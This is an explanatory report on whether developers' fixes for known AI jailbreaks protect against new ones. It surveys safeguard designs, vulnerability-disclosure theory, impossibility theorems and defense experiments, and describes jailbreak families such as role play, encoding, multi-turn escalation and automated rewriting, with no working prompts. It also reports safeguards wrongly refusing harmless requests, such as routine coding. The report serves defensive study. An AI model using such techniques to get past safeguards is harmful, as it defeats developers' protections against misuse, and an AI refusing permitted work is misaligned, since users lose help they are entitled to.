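# Do Fixes for Known Jailbreaks Protect AI Models Against New Ones?

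## What a jailbreak fix is and what it would mean for it to generalize

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures a developer uses to try to keep the model from giving harmful help. Developers learn of jailbreaks from their own staff, hired testers and outside researchers. A fix is any change a developer makes to a model or its safeguards in response to a known jailbreak. It generalizes if it also stops jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet.

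According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations must apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. A thorough enough jailbreak of Fable would give someone something close to Mythos without applying.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

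One layer of protection is in the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adding attacks written by other AI models to that training, so that the model still refuses when someone tries to talk it into complying.

Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that screen requests or outputs and block those they judge harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a fast classifier checks whether a message touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies the answer's threat category and blocks high-risk answers. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and pause the output while a second check runs. On a deliberately difficult test set,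 the two-stage system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

Monitoring checks conversations after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models assess each conversation right after responding and give it a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A false positive is a harmless request or conversation that a safeguard flags or blocks.

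Developers can also act against accounts. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold in its monitoring and may restrict, suspend or ban them. An attacker who gets one harmful answer from the model may therefore lose the account before getting more.

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks requests that the classifiers block out of caution, and narrow if it unlocks one harmful behavior. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Testers apply that definition with varying strictness. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, an attack counted as universal if it got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Elsewhere, Anthropic requires detailed and accurate information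 on most questions in a domain.

Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that needing a new jailbreak for every exchange would raise an attacker's costs and lower the quality of the work.

### Kinds of fix, from narrow to broad

The narrowest fix blocks one prompt. The developer puts the text, or a digital fingerprint of it called a hash, on a blocklist and rejects whatever matches. OpenAI listed blocklists and hash-matching among its guardrails in October 2025. This causes hardly any false positives, since almost no harmless user will type the same text, but it gives little protection because changing a single word defeats an exact match.

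A broader fix is to retrain a classifier on examples. The developer collects attempts that use the reported technique, adds harmless requests for contrast, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The retrained classifier also flags more harmless requests that resemble the attack. When Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier against one reported technique in June 2026, the new version flagged more routine coding and debugging.

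Developers partly choose how many harmless requests a classifier blocks. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin, so that a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. It launched Fable 5 with a margin so wide for biology that almost every biology question went to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Retraining can thus lower false positives as well as raise them, at least when the earlier classifier was crude. The margin remains wide in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of the less capable Opus 5.

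A developer can also retrain the model, which changes what it refuses even with every classifier switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's biology tests, the share of safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, but needless refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1.1% to 2.2%. The nonprofit SecureBio tested both models with their safeguards in place and found larger increases. Refusals of requests it thought the model should refuse rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, and refusals of benign requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole change to training against jailbreaks.

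Redesigning the safeguards is the broadest kind of fix, and usually the slowest. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused far too many harmless requests. The next version reduced the increase in refusals to 0.38%. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that combines external classifiers with small ones that read the model's activations. It uses a fortieth of the computation of the researchers' baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. The two refusal figures are not quite comparable, since 0.38% is an increase on harmless queries and 0.05% is a share of all traffic. Still, the sequence suggests that a broad fix need not annoy more users than a narrow one.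 But it takes research time, which a developer facing a fresh report may not have.

Fractions of a percent matter here because nearly all traffic is harmless. Out of a million harmless requests, a rate of 0.05% means 500 wrong refusals, and 1% means 10,000. The higher rate may be tolerable for monitoring, where a false alarm takes some review time, but it would be much harder to accept if every alarm blocked an answer.

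### Measuring a fix at four distances

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output. If one attempt in ten works and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI also reports results by attacker budget, the number of attempts an attacker gets. With a budget of *n*, the model passes only if all *n* attempts fail.

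Testers must also decide what counts as a successful jailbreak, because a model may agree to help and then help badly. OpenAI therefore runs universal jailbreaks on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks, and counts how many tasks an attacker can complete with all the safeguards in place.

For judging a fix, though, the choice of attacks matters more than either of these. One can test a fix at four distances from the jailbreak that prompted it:

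- the same prompt, word for word;
- a rewording, which keeps the technique and changes the text;
- a variant of the technique, which uses the same underlying weakness in a changed form;
- a different technique, which relies on another weakness.

Suppose the reported jailbreak presents a forbidden request as a scene in a play. A rewording keeps the play but changes the dialogue, a variant might use another kind of fiction, and a different technique would use no fiction. The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Programmers can often point to the faulty lines of code in a program, but nobody can do that in a neural network, so whether two prompts exploit the same weakness is partly a matter of judgment.

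OpenAI's tests of Astra covered roughly this range. The company reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations of established attacks, and searched for new techniques. Neither the old cybersecurity jailbreaks nor the variations produced a working exploit on the company's benchmark. The search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then added mitigations against them. This difference is in the expected direction, but it may be smaller than it looks, because getting some help is easier than completing an exploit. In a separate test of fixed prompts, half came from a held-out attacker, an attacking model whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Without this kind of precaution, a high score may only mean that the model was trained on the test.

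### The same fix with two different results

Results at the four distances alone do not settle whether a fix works, because that also depends on how often attackers make each kind of attempt. Suppose, as an invented example, that every attack succeeded before the fix. The fix then blocks 99% of attempts with the same prompt, 90% of rewordings, 60% of variants and 10% of attempts with a different technique. The overall attack success rate is now the average of the success rates at the four distances, weighted by the share of attempts at each.

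| Distance (invented figures) | Blocked by the fix | Still succeed | Share of attempts if attackers stay put | Share of attempts if attackers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 99% | 1% | 70% | 5% |
| Rewording | 90% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Variant | 60% | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| Different technique | 10% | 90% | 5% | 50% |
| Overall success | | | about 9% | about 59% |

If most attackers go on pasting the prompt they found online, overall success falls from 100% to 0.7 + 2 + 2 + 4.5 = 9.2%. If they switch to whatever still works, which is called displacement, it falls only to about 59%. The fix is the same in both columns, so one could truthfully say either that it cut successful attacks by nine tenths or that most attacks still succeed, depending on the column used.

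The example also shows where further work would help most. Raising the block rate on the original prompt from 99% to 100% lowers attackers' overall success rate by 0.7 percentage points if they don't change techniques and by 0.05 points if they do. Raising the block rate on different techniques from 10% to 50% lowers it by 2 points in the first case and 20 in the second. A test made up only of old prompts would show a 1% success rate whether or not attackers changed techniques, and however well the fix blocked different ones.

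With this fix, displacement alone cannot raise the success rate above its earlier level. Even if every attacker switched to a different technique, 90% of attempts would succeed, compared with 100% before. The number of successful attacks could still rise, because attackers may respond to a fix by trying more often. In the column where attackers move, they would need about 1.7 times as many attempts to get as many successes as before the fix.

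### Terms from software security, and two questions

Software companies have dealt with a related problem for much longer. A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know of or exploit before a patch exists. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that has a patch, but not every machine has installed it. The patch gap is the time between a patch becoming visible and its installation on the machines at risk. During that time the patch can help attackers, who may compare the program before and after the change to learn which flaw the vendor fixed. Security researchers call this patch diffing. The time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first.

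The comparison with jailbreaks is loose, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once, which leaves almost no patch gap, and outsiders get no code to compare. They can still probe the model to see what it now refuses. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic conceded that making its safeguards visible "makes them easier to work around", and expected more false positives as a result. Publishing the jailbreak itself can also inform attackers. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

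Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a fix lowers attackers' overall success once they have had time to switch techniques. The second is whether fixing or publishing a jailbreak reveals the weakness, or others close to it, to attackers who would not otherwise have found them. The invented example covers only the first question, displacement, because it assumes that attackers can already find techniques at every distance from the fixed one.

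## When closing known weaknesses lowers risk, in theory

How much a fix helps depends on how many other weaknesses attackers could use instead and how easily they would find them. Security engineers were debating this long before AI jailbreaks. Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) questioned whether looking for software flaws was reducing break-ins at all.

### Rescorla's argument

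People who look for flaws usually justify the effort with two claims. A flaw does less damage if a defender finds it before an attacker does, and each flaw that defenders find and patch leaves fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla accepted the first claim but doubted the second.

He first compared two histories of the same flaw. If an attacker finds it first, a small group exploits it in secret until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a patch, and because many users install it late, many more attackers exploit the flaw on unpatched machines. If a defender finds it first, nobody exploits it in secret, but the attacks after the patch still happen. Finding the flaw first therefore prevents only the harm from secret exploitation.

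A defender who finds a flaw and keeps quiet might save more than that, because perhaps nobody else will ever find it. Call the probability that an attacker finds it *p*. Disclosing the flaw brings on the public phase for certain, while silence brings on both phases with probability *p*. Disclosure thus reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (secret cost + public cost) > public cost.

Rescorla thought it unlikely that the secret phase adds even 10% to the damage, because heavy use of a secret flaw tends to expose it. If the secret phase did add 10%, *p* would have to exceed 91%.

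Rescorla also assumed that researchers find flaws in random order, because different people examine different parts of a program. This makes *p* small, since it is then at most the share of the program's flaws that anyone ever finds. If a program has 10,000 flaws and people find 100 of them during its life, *p* is at most 1%. So disclosure can be worthwhile if researchers are depleting the supply of flaws, or if the order is not random and attackers tend to find the same flaws as defenders. Rescorla found at best weak signs of depletion in his data.

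Even if fixes steadily deplete the supply of flaws, disclosure might not be worthwhile, because the timing of the damage matters. If attackers would eventually find every flaw, disclosing one now brings the damage forward, and most people would rather have it later. Rescorla assumed the fastest depletion his data allowed and discounted future damage by 3% a year. Discovery by an attacker would then have to be 12% worse than discovery by a defender for disclosure to be worthwhile. With a discount rate of 12%, it would have to be 52% worse. He concluded that the evidence did not show enough benefit to justify the effort of hunting for flaws, though he did not claim to have proved it useless.

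Readers on a cryptography mailing list disputed several of these premises. Thor Lancelot Simon rejected the premise that bugs are found in random order, saying that in his experience other people tended to find the same bugs as he did. Rescorla replied that this was an open question. Later estimates have not settled it. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, compares one study in which other people rediscovered 15% to 22% of flaws with another in which the figure was below 6% a year. Birger Toedtmann told Rescorla that the paper overlooked automated attacks, which might let even a small group do great damage. Such attacks would make the secret phase more damaging. If that phase did three times as much damage as the public one, disclosure would reduce the expected damage whenever *p* exceeded 25%.

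Ariel Waissbein objected to Rescorla that the real benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and works out general solutions. Rescorla's argument partly allows for this, because it covers only the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw. He grants that research into new kinds of flaw, or into automatic defenses, may well be worthwhile.

For jailbreaks, the most important premise is that the public phase does a lot of harm. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it, which he thought might be possible for software whose source code is secret. An AI developer with almost no patch gap is in an even better position. If it fixes a reported jailbreak before anyone publishes it, the public phase may do almost no harm on that model, although the same technique may still work on a competitor's. A fix can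 then be worth making even when *p* is low. But a low *p* also means that the fix prevents few attacks, and the developer must weigh that small benefit against the research time and the false positives.

### Sparse and plentiful flaws

In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) discussed whether the US government should disclose the software flaws it finds or keep them for attacks. He argued that every fix improves security if flaws are sparse, but that if they are plentiful, American and Chinese researchers will mostly find different ones, so patching the American finds will hardly hinder anyone else.

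Dan Geer, another security researcher, addressed the question a few months later in a keynote that Kill Screen reproduces. He said that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are only six, but "has no detectable value" if there are six thousand. Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them. Schneier believed they were plentiful, but neither man gave a count.

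It is hard to say who was right. Geer and Callas (2017), in *To Burn or Not to Burn*, quote the research organization RAND as saying that a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. This suggests that zero-days are plentiful, but the same passage attributes their price partly to a lack of supply. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered flaws. That could be true whether the next flaw takes an expert a week or a year to find, and the difference matters a great deal to attackers.

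Schneier pointed out that some flaws are much easier to find than others, so removing the easy ones, or a whole class at once, can greatly improve security even when flaws are plentiful. He also noted that discoveries cluster. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. In *Simultaneous Discovery of Vulnerabilities*, he objected that estimating the chance of rediscovery from how common flaws are assumes that people find them at random.

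The other refinement comes from Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016), which argues that flaws are sparse within a well-studied program such as the Chrome browser but dense across all the world's software, because programmers keep adding new code. An AI model is like Chrome in that many people attack the same product, but developers retrain or replace their models every few months, and what they learned about the old model's weaknesses may not apply to the new one.

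### How long an attack takes

Much depends on the number of weaknesses, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an attacker has a small chance each hour of finding each weakness in a system. The chance of success in an hour, *P*, is roughly the sum of these chances, and the expected time to success is 1/*P* hours. One system has five weaknesses with a chance of 0.04 each, and another has 200 with a chance of 0.001 each. In both, *P* is about 0.2, so an attacker needs about five hours on average.

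| What changes (invented figures) | Five weaknesses at 0.04 | 200 weaknesses at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| The developer closes four | 25 hours | 5.1 hours |
| The developer closes four, and publicity triples the chance of hitting some neighbors | 8.3 hours (the one left) | 4.2 hours (20 neighbors) |
| The developer halves every chance | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Closing four weaknesses makes the first system five times as hard to break but barely changes the second. Publicity can then make the second system easier to break than it was before the fixes. Closing the four weaknesses lowers *P* by 0.004, and tripling the chance of hitting one neighbor raises it by 0.002, so two neighbors are enough to cancel the benefit. The first system stays harder to break than it was at the start, even if the chance of hitting its only remaining weakness triples.

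In theory, a broad fix can help more than closing weaknesses one at a time. A fix that halves every chance doubles the attacker's time in either system. In the second system, the developer would have to close 100 individual weaknesses to get the same result.

Schneier's point about easy flaws also fits the calculation. A system with four easy weaknesses at 0.03 each and 80 hard ones at 0.001 each again has a *P* of 0.2. Closing the four easy ones raises the expected time from 5 to 12.5 hours, but then closing four hard ones raises it only to 13.2. A developer's first fixes may therefore achieve much more than later ones, so early success may not predict how much later ones will help.

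This calculation is simplified in several ways. Adding up the chances slightly overstates *P* (if the five weaknesses are independent, the exact figure is 18.5%, not 20%). The calculation also assumes the same chance of success every hour, whereas real attackers learn from failure. If the developer bans accounts after suspicious attempts, an attacker may never get five hours. Some attackers also give up. One who stops after eight hours succeeds about 83% of the time when *P* is 0.2, 57% when it is 0.1 and 28% when it is 0.04, so even a moderate delay can prevent many attacks by people with little patience.

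Sharing jailbreaks weakens this protection. Once one attacker finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can start from it instead of spending time finding their own, until the developer responds.

### Why jailbreaks may be plentiful

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) trace jailbreaks to two features of how developers train models. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two conflict with the third. The second is mismatched generalization. A model learns its abilities from a huge range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it may understand and answer a harmful request written in an unusual form that its safety training didn't cover.

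To test the account, Wei and colleagues used techniques based on these ideas to make 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time. They also tested control versions of two techniques, leaving out the part that should create the conflict. Without it, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one technique and from 25% to zero for the other. This supports the idea of competing objectives, although the sample is small and the researchers could not inspect the models' training.

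Both causes suggest that models have many weaknesses. A model has thousands of abilities, and safety training may have missed any of them. Attackers can also combine techniques, and 20 simple ones make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Most of the simple techniques worked on fewer than half of the 32 requests to GPT-4, but the best combination worked on 94%.

A narrow fix can leave a model open to other attacks, as it did with Claude v1.3. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play technique failed on it. It even refused a harmless request that Wei and colleagues framed as role play. Yet at least one of their 28 techniques worked for each of the 32 harmful requests. The training protected against attackers who knew only role play, but anyone willing to try every technique could still succeed.

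More capable models can also have weaknesses that less capable ones lack. Some disguised requests failed on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only because it could not understand them, whereas GPT-4 understood them and often complied. Wei and colleagues infer that larger models and more data will not solve the problem by themselves. They also infer that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise attackers will use abilities of the model that the safeguards cannot handle.

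These models are long obsolete, and their success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The two causes may well persist, but it doesn't follow that models have many separate weaknesses to fix. Thousands of prompts that work for the same reason may be more like one weakness, and a fix aimed at that reason could make all of them less likely to work. Experiments are needed to show whether training against some attacks protects a model against others with the same cause.

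### What the impossibility theorems assume

According to several theorems, certain kinds of safeguards cannot stop every jailbreak. In terms of the calculation above, these theorems concern whether *P* can fall to zero. They do not establish how small *P* is, and the effort an attacker needs depends on that.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad source starts with a weight of α, which safety training makes small. A prompt that the bad source would be much likelier to write than the good one shifts weight toward the bad source, as new evidence shifts a belief. The theorem states that if α is above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad source, and that this prompt needs no more than about

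(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences. Here β measures how much each sentence helps to tell the two sources apart, and ε is the margin in "almost as badly".

The length of the prompt needed to make a model misbehave depends on the logarithm of α, so making the model much safer lengthens that prompt only a little. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for models in the LLaMA family. With β at 5, making α a million times smaller adds fewer than three sentences. The researchers also suspect that the usual safety training raises β while it lowers α, which would make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out on purpose.

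The theorem assumes that a model splits into two such sources, that they stay distinguishable however long the text becomes, and that the bad one behaves badly after any prompt. It also assumes that the developer cannot intervene once the model is running, which leaves out classifiers that screen the answer. It limits the length of the prompt, not the effort needed to find it, and the proof draws that prompt from the bad source, which a real attacker cannot access directly. Wolf and colleagues did produce the effect in a version of Llama 2 by using a substitute for the bad source, but they were eliciting attitudes, such as disagreeableness, and scoring them sentence by sentence. A jailbreak must do a good deal more to produce long and accurate technical help.

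In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no efficient filter outside the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The main assumptions are that a standard kind of cryptographic puzzle is as hard as experts believe, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that it cannot see the model's internals. The filter must also let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything. A companion theorem covers filters on the model's answers, even filters more powerful than the model, but only applies where the harm in an answer is hard to recognize.

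Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum programs that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) offers some practical support, describing a later experiment, inspired by this work, that got forbidden answers past the filters of several commercial chatbots. The experiment makes the gap between a fast filter and a powerful model a real concern, but it doesn't show how hard the gap is to exploit on a system whose developer has prepared for it. The assumption that the filter sees only text also excludes classifiers that read a model's internal activations.

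Two results from 2026 are more general. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no defense wrapped around a model can eliminate all failures if it is continuous (it treats similar prompts similarly) and preserves the model's usefulness. The proof may not apply to a filter that blocks everything above a threshold, because its treatment of prompts changes abruptly there. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, extended Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematical systems to AI safeguards. According to NIST (2026), his proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, but it doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that gets through.

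Vassilev aims to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. He recommends that developers keep searching for jailbreaks, keep updating their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The theorem supports continued searching only in that there will always be more jailbreaks to find. Whether the updates make new exploits harder to find depends on the quantities in the table above. If each update closes four weaknesses out of 200, a developer could keep updating for a long time with little benefit.

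## Experiments that fix known attacks and test the fix on new ones

The two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed don't settle whether training a model against some attacks protects it against others. Researchers test this by building a defense from some known attacks and trying it on others they held out.

### Learning from one example of each attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defenses within hours of release, so the paper suggested that developers might stop trying to build one that resists everything. They could instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a handful of cases.

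The researchers took six published attack strategies. In one, an AI model keeps rewriting a request until the target model complies. The others hide the request inside a writing or programming task, ask the model to attach warnings instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant, lead up to the request over several turns, or encode it. Each strategy also had a variant, such as one with a longer prompt or a different encoding. The researchers ran the strategies on 100 harmful requests to collect examples for building defenses. They then tested the defenses against the original strategies on 100 new requests and against the variants on another 100.

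These tests cover two of the four distances described earlier, rewordings and variants. None used a technique new to the defender.

The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models. In front of each stood Llama Guard 2, a classifier that screened requests but not answers. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of responding to the observed jailbreaks:

- retraining the classifier on jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless requests;
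- having an AI model write text patterns, and rejecting any prompt that matches one;
- turning each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and training a simple statistical classifier on those;
- showing the existing classifier the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt;
- adding a reminder of the model's principles to the user's prompt, which an AI model had revised until it neutralized a similar jailbreak.

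All five also used generated examples. An AI model summarized the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and then wrote similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. Some attempts failed and produced harmless requests.

The retrained classifier did best. After training on one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the variants.

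The difference between these two results matters a great deal to an attacker who can try again. If half of all attempts succeeded before the fix (an invented figure), 0.2% of attempts with an original strategy and 3.2% of attempts with a variant would succeed after it. In 20 independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 4% chance of at least one success with the original strategy and about a 48% chance with the variant.

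The weaker methods lost more of their effect on the variants. Text patterns cut success on the original strategies more than fifteenfold after one example but did much worse when the attack changed form, as one would expect of a method close to a blocklist. The statistical classifier also did much worse on the changed attacks. Oddly, the added reminder sometimes worked better on the variants than on the originals. An earlier study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online also showed that small edits can matter a lot. *Do Anything Now* (2023) reports that changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

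Much of the retrained classifier's advantage came from the generated imitations. When the researchers repeated the one observed jailbreak instead of generating imitations, 12% of attacks succeeded across the two test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of imitations. Using the strongest AI model to write the imitations instead of the weakest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily with each stronger model. A developer with a single jailbreak report can therefore block many more attacks by generating many imitations than by repeating the original, even with a middling model.

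All five methods made the models refuse more harmless requests. The retrained classifier added the fewest refusals, but the test favored it. The researchers had set its threshold so that refusals on the training data would not rise, and the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection. People whose legitimate work resembles an attack could be refused more often, as programmers were when Anthropic retrained its Fable 5 classifier in June 2026.

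Peng and colleagues also say that a quick response would be enough only if the developer notices a jailbreak before malicious users have done much with it and a single failure would not be disastrous. The approach suits misuse that takes a long series of exchanges, but it is a poor defense where one answer could do great harm.

### Teaching a model to recognize the parts

The strongest jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues tested were new combinations of old techniques. If most new jailbreaks are too, a defense that recognizes the techniques might stop combinations nobody has tried. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense based on this idea.

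Researchers analyzed 13 jailbreak techniques and listed 21 "meta-operations", basic manipulations that conceal what a prompt is asking for, such as replacing or translating words. They trained small open models to look for these manipulations and reason about the prompt's real purpose before answering. Further training rewarded correct and consistent reasoning, with a bonus for identifying manipulations that were not on the list.

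Pu and colleagues tested with three attacks from 2024 that the list largely covered and four from 2025 that it did not. Splitting the attacks by date matches a developer's situation better than splitting them at random, because a developer has to defend against future attacks.

On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models, the older attacks succeeded 67% of the time on average before training and 0.7% afterwards. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 92% to 4.2%. With R2D, a rival defense that also makes the model reason about safety, the older attacks succeeded 7% of the time and the newer ones 29%.

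After the first stage of training, in which the model learned from worked examples, the success rates of two older attacks had fallen from 94% and 79% to 3% and 5%, but the four newer attacks still succeeded about 25% of the time. Adding standard reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, cut that to about 15%, and the bonus for unfamiliar manipulations lowered it further. The size of that last drop is uncertain because the figures in this comparison for the complete method on Qwen are identical to those reported elsewhere for Llama 3.1 8B, which looks like a copying error. The 4.2% in the main results is probably more reliable.

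The gains were also uneven. Pu and colleagues repeated the training with manipulations from only two or three attack methods and tested the model on the others. Training on two methods that disguise requests as stories, documents or code protected the model well against unfamiliar attacks. Training on PAIR (the automatic rewriting attack from Peng's experiment) and FlipAttack (which scrambles text) protected it much less. The researchers suspect that protection depends on similarity between attacks at a higher level than wording. A model that has learned to recognize one kind of misleading context may recognize another, but this teaches it little about scrambled text. If they are right, the value of a fix depends partly on luck, because the developer does not know which jailbreak will come next.

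The training did not make the models more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, Qwen2.5-7B refused 15.1% before training and 8.2% after, though the general quality of its answers fell slightly. All the attacks were text prompts, however, and the researchers left attacks spread over several turns or hidden in images for later work.

### Training without any jailbreaks

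A defense may not need jailbreaks as training examples. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns the output of a fifth of a model's attention heads up or down while the model processes a prompt, without changing the model's weights. Attention heads are the components that control how much the model's processing of one word depends on the others. The researchers fitted the method with only 30 examples, half harmful and half harmless, on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

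They tested it on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine families: plain requests with no disguise, jailbreaks written by people, prompts from PAIR, and six families produced by automated searches for strings of text that weaken a model's refusals. With no defense, the models rejected 71% of the prompts on average. That average rose to 96.6% when the training examples came from three families (plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and one automated search), and to 96.4% when they were all plain requests.

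That average slightly overstates the protection, because the six automated searches resemble each other and some of the models already resisted them well. But the result also holds for the attack families that differ most. Training on plain requests alone raised the rejection of PAIR prompts from 49% to 94% and of human-written jailbreaks from 57% to 94%. On two of the five models, it protected better against human-written jailbreaks than the mixed training, which had included some. DeepSeek 7B, one of the two, rejected 93% of them after training on plain requests and 73% after the mixed training. The mixed set had only five examples from each family, which may have been too few for the models to learn much about any of them.

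A likely explanation is that the method teaches a model nothing about attacks, and may simply have made the models act more reliably on signs of harm that they could already detect under the disguise. The refusals in the training data were modeled on ones that each model already gave. Jailbreaks were still useful training examples, since human-written ones alone gave the best average, 98.3%.

With plain requests only, the models answered 98.5% of ordinary harmless requests. They refused 10.3% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 8.6% before. The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole model, on the mixed set of 30 examples. The fine-tuned models rejected 96.1% of the attacks, almost the same as with AttentionSwitch. But a defense can look very general by refusing nearly everything, and these models answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless requests.

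The table shows how much each defense lowered the attack success rate, both on the kinds of attack used to build it and on held-out kinds. For AttentionSwitch, every prompt that the model did not reject counts as a successful attack.

| Defense | Kinds of attack used to build it | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier (Peng and colleagues) | more than 240-fold | more than 15-fold (variants only) |
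| Recognizing manipulations (Pu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B) | about 100-fold (67% to 0.7%) | about 22-fold (92% to 4.2%) |
| R2D, in the same test | about 10-fold (67% to 7%) | about 3-fold (92% to 29%) |
| AttentionSwitch, plain requests only (Obidov and colleagues) | about 14-fold (9.6% to 0.7%) | about 8-fold (31% to 3.9%) |

The rows come from different models, attacks and ways of judging success, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. But within each row, the fix works less well on the held-out attacks, and the gap is smallest for the defense that didn't learn from any jailbreaks.

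### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that jailbreaks do not all disable a model's refusals in the same way. Several researchers had suggested that they work in much the same way, in which case one good fix might stop most of them.

The researchers ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, on five small open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations at the end of a prompt, to predict whether each jailbreak would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On attack methods included in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

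Next, the researchers took the ten most successful attacks and held out each one in turn. The probes' average accuracy on the held-out attack was typically under 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. In those cases, activations that went with success under the familiar attacks went with failure under the new one. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which the probes transferred better.

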